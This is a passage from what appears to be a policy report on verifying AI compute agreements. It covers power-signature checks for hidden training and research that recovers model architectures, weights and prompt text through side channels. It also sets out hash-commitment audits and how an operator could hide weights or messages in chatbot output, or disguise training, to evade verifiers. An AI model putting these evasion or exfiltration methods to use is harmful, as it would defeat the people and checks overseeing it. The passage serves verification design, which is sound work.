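All of these results come from one chip and one small model. Some details of the method would have to change for larger models. For example, a five-second window is too short to contain a full training step of Llama 3.1 405B, which takes 6.2 seconds. The nearest evidence for a whole site is the simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

A commercial operator would have much more to declare, since it might serve dozens of models, with prompts of every length and demand that changes through the day. Kimpson did not test how the reference, or the effort of recording it, grows as the declaration gets longer. A longer declaration would probably also make the check less strict, because a wider range of signals would count as normal and the operator could make hidden training resemble any of them.

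Kimpson fixed the disguises in advance, so the test did not cover an operator who adjusts its training in response to the detector. He also left out the disguise that had most reduced detection in earlier studies of classifiers. A well-resourced state could try to imitate a declared signature, and nobody has measured how hard that would be.

The method also depends on what the agreement requires. Kimpson points out that unusual behaviour is hard to detect when permitted behaviour is open-ended. A treaty can limit what is permitted by requiring the operator to declare every workload, so that any undeclared work breaks the rules. The check would suit a cloud company poorly if its customers could run anything without declaring it first.

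### What an alarm means

An alarm means that the chip's signal did not resemble the declared work, not that the chip was training a model. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared non-AI programs. These alarms were correct, since the programs were undeclared, but a rule against training would not forbid such programs. Like the site detector, the check also flagged training that discarded every update. A higher score is not stronger evidence of training, because hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work all scored in the same range.

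Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out those inspections, defines an anomaly in its safeguards glossary as an unusual observable condition that "might result from diversion of nuclear material". The glossary also has a milder term, discrepancy, for an inconsistency between an operator's records and what inspectors observe, which may have an innocent cause. Denying inspectors access they are entitled to can itself count as an anomaly. An AI agreement could likewise treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, and an unjustified refusal to answer them as more serious.

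A mismatch between the signals and the declared work may have many innocent explanations. An operator may have changed its software, made a mistake in its declaration, or had to depart from what it declared for a good reason. The verifier also has to allow for the detector's false-alarm rate.

The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that the declared job ran, even when the monitor works. As with any structural check, a different job with the same structure, such as a fine-tuned copy of the declared model, would probably pass.

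To investigate an alarm, inspectors may need to look at the code again, and possibly at data that the signature check was supposed to keep private. Scher and Thiergart accept that the operator may have to reveal sensitive material during such an investigation. Each false alarm could therefore expose some of an honest operator's secrets. A verifier that wanted to see more than the agreement normally allows would also have reason to favour a low threshold, so the parties would need to agree on the threshold and the alarm rule before monitoring begins.

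## What structural evidence gives away

An alarm can lead inspectors to an operator's secrets, but monitoring may reveal some of them even if no alarm sounds. Designers often prefer structural checks because they expect them to disclose less than content checks, which is true only of some sensors. How much a sensor discloses depends mainly on how finely it measures and how many chips it covers at once.

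### Why coarse signals should reveal little

A chip's power draw depends mostly on which operations it performs and very little on the numbers involved. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) measured the magnetic field around the power cables of Nvidia graphics chips. The field changed with the type of operation and the size of the input, but the values in the input had no noticeable effect. On this evidence, a similar probe might reveal that a prompt was long but not what it contained.

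A slow sensor also passes on very little information. A site meter that takes two 16-bit readings a second produces 32 bits a second, or about 126 megabytes a year. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model used in earlier examples take up 140 gigabytes, so the meter would need about 1,100 years to transmit them, even if every bit it recorded were part of a weight. Text needs about 17 bits per token, so the meter could pass on at most two tokens a second for the whole building.

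Some structural checks need no continuous readings. In an essay on confidential computing, a fellow at MIRI compares a cable's limited bandwidth to a robot built too weak to lift more than 5 kilograms. An inspector can confirm either limit without watching what the machine does. The bandwidth limit between groups of chips, which Harack and colleagues class as a blunt mechanism, works this way.

### Architecture from power and radio signals

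Most of the evidence against structural checks comes from security research, where the observer is trying to steal information rather than verify a computation. One target is a model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Good architectures take time and money to find, and companies often keep theirs secret.

Maia and colleagues recovered network architectures with a three-dollar sensor that took 47,000 readings a second. They recorded networks whose layers they knew, then tested their method on 64 others. It labelled 96.8 per cent of the readings with the correct type of operation and reproduced the full sequence of operations for 40 of the 64 networks. For one common type of layer, it estimated settings such as size with 96 to 97 per cent accuracy. When the researchers trained seven reconstructed image classifiers from scratch, the copies performed almost as well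 as the originals.

The sensor had to sit within millimetres of the power cable, as a verifier's probe would. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, avoided this by recording radio emissions from five consumer graphics chips. They identified the type of layer with 97.6 per cent accuracy and its settings with 94.0 per cent across 260 architectures new to their method. The method still worked through a concrete wall and at distances of up to 6 metres. They reduced the recordings to 10,000 readings a second before analysing them.

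Both methods work best when the observer can practise on similar equipment. When Xiao and colleagues trained on one generation of chips and tested on another, accuracy in identifying layer types fell to about 70 per cent. Neither study reconstructed a large language model spread over many chips, but Xiao and colleagues recovered variants of BERT, an early language model, and showed that the signals of larger models also have visible structure.

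These results are a particular problem for signature checks, because a signal that can distinguish the declared model from others must carry some information about that model. An operator who shares detailed recordings of a secret architecture may therefore be revealing part of it. This matters less if the model's design is already public.

Stealing weights requires much finer measurements. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a small two-layer network by placing a probe directly above an exposed chip and taking 20 billion readings a second, about 2,000 times the rate of the current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used to recognise training. At this level of detail, the numbers in a calculation do affect the signal. Horvath and colleagues also detected emissions through glass, from 100 centimetres away, while a chip ran a language model, but they describe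 that part as exploratory.

### Text from the choice of experts

The work a chip does depends more on what the words mean in mixture-of-experts models, a widely used design, than in other models. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Two prompts of the same length can therefore use different weights. An observer who can see which experts are active can learn something about the content of the computation from its structure.

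Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that has 24 layers with 32 experts each and uses four experts per layer for every token. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to:

log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits

Over 24 layers, the maximum is about 363 bits per token. Real choices are less varied, and Nuriyev and Kulp estimate an upper limit of 206 bits. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes fewer than 18 bits, which leaves a lot of room for redundancy and noise.

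A second model was trained on 100 million tokens of web pages to translate expert choices back into text. On new passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens exactly. A simpler program that considered each token separately recovered 63.1 per cent, so context accounted for much of the improvement.

Nuriyev and Kulp started from a complete and correct list of the chosen experts, not one obtained from a power meter or other sensor. When they replaced some of the choices with random ones, accuracy fell but the decoder still recovered some text. They did not test long passages or whether a decoder trained on one model works on another.

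Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, went further and inferred expert activity from real hardware. At best, they inferred patients' private details from prompts based on health records with 99.8 per cent success, and reconstructed a model's answers with 92.8 per cent success. Their observer needed either a program on the same processor as the model or access to detailed performance counters on the graphics chip. Either gives a much closer view than the nine once-a-second readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training.

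During prefill, Ding and colleagues could see only how many of a prompt's tokens went to each expert, but these totals still varied with the prompt's subject. Loads differed clearly for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, but for only 85 between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer. Totalling each expert's tokens over a single prompt is therefore a weak way to hide its subject. A busy chip mixes tokens from many users, which should blur the pattern further, but a verifier should test this before relying on it.

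Encrypting a chip's memory is not enough to hide everything about the text a model processes. A fellow at MIRI points out that an observer may still see the pattern of memory accesses, which in a mixture-of-experts model partly depends on the text.

### Topics from encrypted traffic

Network traffic leaks information in a similar way. A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as it generates them, and encryption hides the words in each piece but not its size or timing. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether size and timing reveal a conversation's topic. The researchers sent 28 commercial models questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations.

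McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by precision averaged over different levels of recall. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent. Packet sizes were usually the main clue. With Mistral Large, classifiers using only sizes scored 100 per cent, while those using only timing scored at most 64. McDonald and Bar Or also projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, then for 17 models an eavesdropper could still find a fifth of those conversations without a false alarm.

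*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compares coarse and detailed traffic readings from 60,000 conversations with ten open models. The sizes of the bursts of response traffic identified the model 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 23.1 per cent for the total volume of the response and 10 per cent for guessing. Detailed response traffic also identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to, such as code generation or mathematical reasoning, 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.1 per cent for volume alone and 16.7 per cent for guessing.

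The traffic was enough to tell apart even two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base, because further training had changed how one of them answered. A power signature would probably not show this change. Detailed traffic might help a verifier notice a fine-tuned copy of an approved model, but it would also reveal more about users' prompts.

The observer saw each of these conversations separately. A byte counter on the link to a whole group of chips adds together the traffic from thousands of conversations, so the attack would not work directly on its readings. It could work on data from a network tap that records every packet separately.

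### Which signals a verifier would hold

The most alarming results come from signals that a verifier has no reason to collect. Baker and colleagues mention using high-level measurements, such as power draw, to tell AI development from deployment, so the results that matter most for such a scheme are those based on similar measurements.

| Signal | What researchers recovered | Would a structural check collect it? |
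|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field at a power cable, 47,000 readings per second (Maia and colleagues) | Full sequence of operations in 40 of 64 networks | Yes, a current probe on each chip is very similar |
| Radio emissions, reduced to 10,000 readings per second (Xiao and colleagues) | Layer types with 97.6% accuracy | No, but the reduced rate is within a probe's range |
| Field above an exposed chip, 20 billion readings per second (Horvath and colleagues) | Weights of a small network | No |
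| List of chosen experts (Nuriyev and Kulp) | 91.2% of tokens | No |
| Detailed activity on shared hardware (Ding and colleagues) | 92.8% success in reconstructing answers | No |
| Burst sizes in one conversation (Pouryousef and colleagues) | Which of ten models answered, 86.9% of the time | Only if it records separate packets |
| Total response volume of one conversation (Pouryousef and colleagues) | Which of ten models answered, 23.1% of the time | No, it would count many conversations together |

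A probe on each chip therefore deserves the most suspicion among the sensors verification researchers have tested. A meter for the whole site is much less likely to reveal a model's design or its users' words.

### What a rival learns from coarse readings

A reading can contain very few bits and still reveal a secret. Suppose the military planners from the earlier chatbot example have their own cluster, which usually draws 1 megawatt at night. An hourly meter produces only 24 numbers a day. But if it shows 3 megawatts on four nights in a row, a rival can tell without reading any prompts that the planners are unusually busy, perhaps because they are preparing an operation.

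Companies also want to protect their schedules, because the start and end of a long training run indicate to competitors when the next model might be released. The number of chips and the length of the run give a rough idea of its cost. A verifier checking a compute cap needs much the same figures, even though the rule only requires knowing whether the total is below the cap.

Timing can also reveal the approximate size of a model. The usual estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token, so:

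parameters × tokens per step ≈ operations per second × seconds per step ÷ 6

Training Llama 3.1 405B used 16,384 chips and took 6.2 seconds per step. A rival who knew only those two figures might assume that each chip achieved 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 6.6 × 10¹⁸ per second for the cluster. The formula then gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸ for the product of parameters and tokens per step. If the rival guessed 16 million tokens per step, the estimate would be about 420 billion parameters, close to the true 405 billion. A guess of 8 million tokens would give about 850 billion parameters, and a guess of 32 million would give about 210 billion. An inspector can count the chips, and a meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough to time such steps.

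If the operator declares its parameter and token counts, the verifier can work backwards to calculate utilisation. This shows how efficiently the developer's software uses its chips, which a competitor would like to know.

How much new information structural evidence gives a rival depends on what the rival already knows. Harack and colleagues note that states can discover the broad shape of each other's investments in computing and power without cooperation. A total chip count at a well-known commercial site may add little, but a minute-by-minute record of a military site could add a lot.

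### The sampling-rate example

If a verifier can recognise training with a slower sensor, it can avoid recording detail that would mainly help a spy. Gargiulo and Kulp provide the clearest data on this. They repeatedly halved the number of readings in their recordings until only one in 256 remained, or about 38,000 a second, and their classifier's accuracy fell from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent. Accuracy was lowest, 92.1 per cent, at twice that final rate, so chance probably explains part of the difference.

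The small loss makes sense because discarding 255 of every 256 readings removed very little of the signal. A recording can represent fluctuations only up to half its sampling rate, which is about 19,000 Hz at the reduced rate. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, frequencies above 20,000 Hz held at most about 1.5 per cent of the signal's power in any phase of training or in inference.

A verifier could limit its sensor to 38,000 readings a second, because faster readings contributed little to recognising training. Such a sensor would be about 500,000 times slower than the equipment that Horvath and colleagues used to extract weights.

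But nobody has shown that the thinned recordings conceal the operator's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only whether a classifier could still identify the type of work. Thinning preserved most of the information the classifier uses, and it may have preserved the secrets too. Maia and colleagues recovered architectures at 47,000 readings a second, which is close to the thinned rate, and Xiao and colleagues did so at 10,000, though from a different signal. Both teams' target models were smaller and simpler than a modern chatbot.

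The number of bits the thinned probe can collect does not rule out that it captures text either. At 16 bits a reading, it would collect about 610,000 bits a second, enough to encode 36,000 tokens. That is roughly 25 times the output per chip in Lucid Computing's estimate for a recent rack. The probe almost certainly captures far less text than this, if it captures any.

Researchers could test this directly with the recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp published, which cover 17 language models. They could keep fewer and fewer samples and try each time to identify the model and its layer sizes. With new recordings of varied prompts, they could also try to identify the text. The aim would be to find a sampling rate at which training is still recognisable but these attempts fail. A better method might still succeed later, as McDonald and Bar Or found that their classifiers kept improving as they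 were trained on more traffic.

A much slower rate may be possible. The simulated site detector described earlier needs only two readings a second, about 19,000 times fewer than the thinned probe. Rahman and Tajdari classified individual chips with one reading a second, but they used several counters that the prover controls. A verifier might have to accept a faster probe to get readings it can trust.

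### Other ways to limit a sensor

Combining many chips in one reading protects individual jobs. If 4,000 chips fluctuate independently, their combined variation is about √4,000, or 63, times that of one chip, so any single chip's pattern is hard to find. A site meter can therefore hide separate conversations while still showing the rhythm of a large training run, whose chips work in sync. But it also hides a small forbidden job on a few chips, and it still reveals how busy the whole site is.

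The verifier can also discard raw recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp's method reduces about 50 million readings to 30 numbers and then to one label. If a device performs those steps on site and deletes the readings, nobody can analyse them later with better tools. But inspectors would have less evidence to examine after an alarm. The parties could compromise by keeping recordings under joint seal for a fixed period.

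A sealed device could go further and release only "yes" or "no". Harack and colleagues propose single-purpose equipment outside the AI chip. Both sides could test it or make it together, since it does not need the most advanced manufacturing. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused effort to develop, but they do not describe a finished power sensor of this kind.

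Many yes-or-no answers together can reveal a lot. A device that answered every five seconds would produce 17,280 answers a day, which could reveal a cluster's schedule quite precisely, while one answer a day would reveal much less. The question must also stay fixed. If a verifier could change the threshold each time, asking whether power exceeded 2 megawatts, then 3, then 2.5, ten answers would narrow a steady reading to about a thousandth of its possible range.

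Delay is another option, and Harack and colleagues treat its length as negotiable between the parties. A monthly average that arrives three months late reveals little about a military operation in progress, but it may also arrive too late for other states to respond to a violation.

Finally, the operator can disguise the signal. McDonald and Bar Or tested three protections for chatbot traffic: adding random padding, sending tokens in batches and inserting fake packets. On one model, each protection lowered the classifiers' score only from about 98 per cent to between 93 and 95 per cent. Larger batches reduced the score more. On two Gemini models that sent about 55 tokens at a time, the classifiers still scored above 80 per cent, but they would have been almost useless for finding one conversation in 10,000.

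To keep power and radio signals from revealing a model's design, Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy inference alongside the real work, and Nuriyev and Kulp suggest balancing the load between experts or adding dummy computation. Dummy work could also hide training from an inspector, so an agreement would need to specify which of these measures are allowed and require the operator to declare any it uses.

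Each of these measures also reduces what the verifier can establish. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that totals alone are not enough to expose covert development. If a sensor discloses too little, it no longer helps the verifier check the rule.

### A checklist for judging a sensor

An essay on AI agreements in War on the Rocks, a website about defence, recommends asking what the parties must observe, who must reveal it, what else the observation discloses and whether detection would come in time. For a particular sensor, those concerns lead to more specific questions:

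1. **What fact does the rule require?** If the rule concerns the size of a cluster, a count of chips may be enough, and there is no reason to install a power probe.
2. **How many chips does one reading cover?** A reading from one chip needs a stronger justification than a total for the site.
3. **What is the slowest rate that works?** The designer should show how detection changes as the rate falls, and limit the rate in hardware so that a software update cannot raise it.
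4. **Has anyone attacked these exact readings?** Tests should try to recover architecture, text and weights on the chips and models in question, including mixture-of-experts models. Good detection after thinning does not count as such a test.
5. **What could a rival add from other sources?** Step times become more revealing when combined with a declared chip count, and a power curve becomes more revealing when combined with news of a military exercise.
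6. **What leaves the device, and how often?** The parties should count every label, alarm and error message, as well as the planned reports.
7. **Who can change the device or keep its recordings?** Neither side should be able to alter the test alone, and the agreement should set a date for deleting raw data.
8. **How late can the answer arrive?** The delay should be long enough to protect current operations but short enough to leave time for a response.
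9. **What happens if someone steals the data?** A sensor that is acceptable to the treaty partner may still expose the operator to a third country or a competitor.

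## Recording a computation and re-running samples of it

Rules about training data or approved models depend on content that power sensors can't detect and that a prover will rarely want to show an inspector. The main proposal for checking such rules without revealing the content to an inspector resembles a financial audit. The prover keeps a full record of its computing and gives the verifier only short fingerprints of it. Later the verifier picks parts of the record at random, and a sealed facility repeats the computation in those parts and reports whether the results match.

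### From capture to verdict

Suppose the operator of the 4,000-chip chatbot cluster has agreed to run only approved models. Under the design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a check would go as follows:

1. Prompts enter the building and answers leave it on optical cables. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, computes a hash of each stretch of traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes.
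2. The operator stores the traffic, along with a list of which stretches contain which conversations and which model and settings produced each answer.
3. Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator brings the matching traffic and the model's weights into the neutral facility. Computers there hash the traffic again and confirm that it matches what the verifier received.
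5. They run the declared model on the same prompt and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
6. They test the computation against the rule, in this case by checking that the weights are on the approved list.
7. If the computers agree, the facility releases a result, which may be no more than "pass".

The operator fails the check outright if it cannot produce the traffic or if the traffic does not match its hash. If a re-run gives a different answer, the parties have to investigate, because the declaration may be false or some equipment may have malfunctioned.

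### What a commitment guarantees

A hash can serve as a commitment because changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same hash. Once the verifier has the hash, the prover can no longer replace the record with a more innocent-looking one without detection.

A prover can commit to millions of records with a single commitment. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a vector commitment, which fixes every entry in a list together with its position and lets the prover open one entry without revealing the others. The usual construction is a Merkle tree. The prover hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the hashes in pairs until one hash remains. To open one record out of a million, the prover supplies that record and about 20 other hashes, which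 the verifier uses to recompute the final hash.

A plain hash does not hide data that the verifier can guess. If a record could only be "yes" or "no", the verifier could hash both words and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

The verifier has to choose its samples unpredictably and after receiving the commitments. If the prover knew the choice in advance, it could do honest work for the chosen records and invent the rest. If it could still edit the records after learning the choice, it could correct the chosen ones before handing them over. Under these conditions, the prover has to decide which records to falsify without knowing which ones the verifier will check.

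A prover can commit to an invented record as easily as to a true one, so the facility has to re-run the work. A commitment also doesn't show that the record covers everything the chips did.

### Training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early version of this check for large training runs. In this scheme, software built into each chip pauses it at random moments, about once every ten days, and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. The prover saves a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the training data in the order it was used, and periodic copies of the weights (checkpoints). Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, and the prover has to supply a transcript that accounts for every hash they find.

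The number of inspections needed depends on the size of the run. In one of Shavit's examples, the world has ten million chips, each capable of 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A run of 10²⁵ operations spread over 30 days needs about 1,300 of them. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a chip with a relevant hash, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips a month. Shavit estimates that this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. That 90 per cent chance strictly applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a hash from the first 10²⁵ operations does not show a violation.

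Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier repeats only some segments. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Shavit took this step from proof of learning, a method for showing who trained a model.

A prover might still write a false transcript that ends in the real weights. In the crudest case, the prover would claim that the finished weights were the random starting point and that no training took place. Shavit would therefore require the prover to generate the starting weights from a short seed, using a public random-number generator. He also suggests that the prover commit to its data and settings before training, when it cannot yet know what weights the run will produce.

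Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed and tested these ideas in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They compute the seed from the hashes of all the training data, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document would produce an entirely different order, so a prover cannot easily find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

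The second tool uses the fact that a model temporarily memorises what it has just seen. If a segment really trained on the declared data, the model's error on those data should drop at the next checkpoint relative to its error on similar data it never saw. Testing 1 per cent of the data in every segment and running the other new checks takes about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training, not counting the computing needed to re-run segments.

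Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with training divided into 18 segments. The tests exposed a transcript that joined two separate runs, another with artificially constructed checkpoints, and runs that had skipped some of the declared data. The memorisation test cannot detect data that was secretly added, because the verifier does not have that data to test. Re-running a segment did reveal added data, even when it made up only 5 per cent of the segment.

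However, the verifier first has to pick the right segment. Large additions to a few segments cause a visible jump in the weights, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that modest ones would escape detection. They also assume that the verifier is allowed to see everything, and they leave confidentiality to later work. Shavit addresses confidentiality with a "trusted cluster", an early version of the neutral facility.

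### Recording traffic instead of chips

Shavit's scheme needs security features that many existing chips lack. The 2026 designs record network traffic instead, which works with any chip. Cankaya and colleagues place their device where the data centre's cables connect to the outside. Much of their design deals with the two parties' distrust of each other.

The prover worries that the verifier's device will send out more than hashes, so a passive splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives the prover a copy of everything the device sends. The prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that the device sent nothing else. The prover's own equipment then retransmits the hashes on a different schedule, in case the device hides a message in their timing.

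The verifier worries that ordinary traffic could carry hidden messages, either in packet fields that can hold almost any number or in the timing of the gaps between packets. To prevent this, the device overwrites the free fields with random numbers that both sides helped generate and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not yet tested one.

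Taps at the edge of a data centre do not record work that stays inside, so they could help catch a hidden training run only when somebody tried to send out the result. For inference, the system overview suggests tapping smaller units of a few hundred chips. Monitoring training requires taps either around the whole cluster or on its internal cables, which carry far more data.

### Output that the declared work does not explain

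If the taps cannot detect hidden work, the verifier can try to stop the results of that work from leaving the building. But a chatbot's answers leave the building all day, and an operator could alter their wording to carry a secret message.

Each token can carry about 17 bits, so a 1,000-token answer has room for up to 17,000 hidden bits. Suppose the facility runs the declared model on the same prompt, with the same random numbers for choosing tokens. If it reproduces the answer exactly, the declared work accounts for every token and there is no room for a hidden message. But small rounding differences might leave one position in ten where either of two tokens could be the honest result. The operator could send one bit at each of these positions by choosing between the two tokens, for a total of 100 bits, or 0.1 bits per token.

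This is close to the best current estimate. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied how an attacker might smuggle a model's weights out through its answers. From their results, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that about 0.1 bits per token remain after re-running. For 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second:

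200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, the 140 GB of weights in the 70-billion-parameter example would take about eight hours to leak out, compared with less than three minutes without re-running. Divided among groups of 128 chips, the remaining leak is about 26 kilobits per second per group, roughly a fortieth of the bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed. Taps around each group would therefore make hidden training across groups extremely slow, but if the taps were only at the edge of the building, a secretly trained model could still leak out overnight.

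*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, bases a verification scheme on this measure. The verifier records commitments to a cluster's encrypted traffic, then challenges the prover to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would probably have produced a randomly chosen output. The better the permitted computation predicts the output, the less room the output has for the results of undeclared work. The paper includes a plan for a prototype.

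An operator could also falsify some answers completely and hope that nobody samples them. If 1 per cent of the tokens carry the full 17 bits, the average is 0.17 bits per token, slightly more than the rounding differences allow. At 0.1 per cent, it is 0.017 bits. So after a few hundred samples, the verifier gains more from making results repeatable than from taking more samples.

Faked hardware failures could leak much less information. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day in a cluster of this size. An operator who chose exactly where each failure cut off an answer could send out about a kilobit a day. Cankaya and colleagues do not limit messages hidden in incoming traffic, since users may type anything.

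### How many samples are enough

If 1 per cent of the records are false, a random sample has a 99 per cent chance of being a true one. The chance that 300 samples include at least one false record is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

More generally, if a fraction *p* of the records is false, *n* samples catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Samples | Chance of catching a false record if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | False share that a clean result rules out, with 95% confidence |
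|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | Above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | Above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | Above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | Above 0.10% |

*If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a shortcut for the last column: after *n* clean samples, the share of false records is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. The chance of discovery also grows as samples accumulate. An operator that falsifies 0.1 per cent of its records has a 26 per cent chance of being caught on a day with 300 samples, and a 95 per cent chance over ten such days.

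The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so checking a huge data centre takes no more samples than checking a small one. But the remaining 1 per cent can be a very large number of records. The system overview assumes about 17 billion requests a day for 200,000 chips, and 1 per cent of that is 170 million. If just one of the day's requests were for help with a nerve agent, 300 random samples would have about one chance in 57 million of including it. Sampling can deter large-scale cheating, but enforcing a rule that even one forbidden answer would break requires a filter on every request.

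The calculation's most important assumption is that the record is complete. Chips in a secret building produce no records, and neither does traffic sent over a hidden radio link that bypasses the taps. If either exists, 300 clean samples show only that most of the declared work is genuine. Cankaya and colleagues therefore require physical monitoring of the whole site, but their design does not provide it.

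The formula also requires the facility to recognise every false record it opens and each sample to be an independent draw. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, gives an example in which the verifier re-runs 50 batches of 64 conversations each. He counts them as 3,200 samples, which would give a 96 per cent chance of detection if 0.1 per cent of records are false. That figure holds if the false records are scattered at random. If the operator falsifies whole batches, the verifier effectively has only 50 samples, and its chance of detection falls to about 5 per cent. Drawing the conversations from many more batches would fix this, although the facility might then have to re-run the rest of each batch.

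Training has far fewer records to sample. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model from the compute cap example is trained for 940,000 iterations and saves a checkpoint every 1,000, which divides the run into 940 segments. If a tenth of the segments are false, re-running 29 random ones gives 95 per cent confidence of catching at least one false segment, and takes about 3 per cent of the original training compute. If only nine are false, the verifier would have to re-run more than a quarter of the segments for the same confidence.

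### Results that differ between runs and machines

A re-run may fail to match even when everyone is honest. Chips round after each step of a sum, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In a language model, the order can depend on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip handles together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

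The simplest way to handle small differences between a recorded computation and its re-run is to accept results that are close enough. But any tolerance gives a dishonest prover room to cheat and an excuse for a mismatch. The problem is worse in training, where small errors build up over many iterations. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* notes that two models trained on different types of chip can end up with different weights even when the data order and random seed are the same. It also cites work showing that a prover can exploit these errors to forge a transcript.

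For inference, Cankaya shows that a tolerance is usually unnecessary. He ran widely used, unmodified inference software on several types of Nvidia chip and got identical results, bit for bit, as long as five facts stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, including their number format
- the way the model is divided among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch

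Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, so recording it takes one extra number for each pass through the model. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software combined partial sums in whichever order they finished.

The facility can re-run samples without using the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a 4-billion-parameter model, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. He did not imitate a mixture-of-experts model, but he expects the method to extend to them.

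Exact re-running can also use rounding errors to detect undeclared work. If an operator secretly processed extra requests alongside the declared ones, the larger batch would often change the last digits of the declared answers. But in Cankaya's tests, this effect disappeared for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical answers.

Software can instead make results independent of batch size. Cankaya cites one version that reduced output by about 20 per cent, and reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek achieved this independence with minimal overhead in its V4 model. The operator would then not need to record batch sizes, but the answers would no longer reveal a hidden request in the batch. An agreement might therefore require software whose results do depend on batch size.

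Cankaya did not test training. The backward pass in training more often uses routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Repeatable alternatives exist, and he notes that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable.

### Storage and delay

Cankaya and colleagues expect storage to cost a negligible fraction of what a data centre costs, but the volumes are large. When a chatbot sends one token at a time, each token comes with about 200 bytes of formatting. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that adds up to 80 GB per second, or about 7 million GB a day. An operator that could regenerate the formatting exactly would only have to store the tokens, which at four bytes each would take up a fiftieth of that space.

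Checkpoints make training transcripts large. A common training method stores two extra numbers for each weight, which the facility also needs. With these extra numbers at four bytes each, a checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 700 GB, and 940 checkpoints take up about 660,000 GB. Saving fewer checkpoints would reduce storage but make each re-run longer.

Re-running a sample of inference is fast. Cankaya's sample has 3,200 conversations averaging 6,000 tokens. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, re-running them takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could do in under three hours. Emulating the chip in software is much slower, but on his figures around 30 server processors could probably re-run a sample of this size every day.

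Training takes longer to re-run. A segment of 1,000 iterations occupied 16,000 chips for about 17 minutes, so a facility with 160 chips would need about 29 hours to repeat it, and more than a month to repeat 29 segments. The facility would also have to imitate how the 16,000 chips combined their results. To reduce the work, Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover repeat the chosen segment on its own chips and save closely spaced checkpoints, so that the verifier re-runs only a few of the short stretches between them.

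*If you can't trust then verify* suggests that training methods with little communication could help, because a facility could re-run one group's work separately. These methods would make a declared training run easier to audit, but they also threaten bandwidth limits and would make an undeclared run easier to hide.

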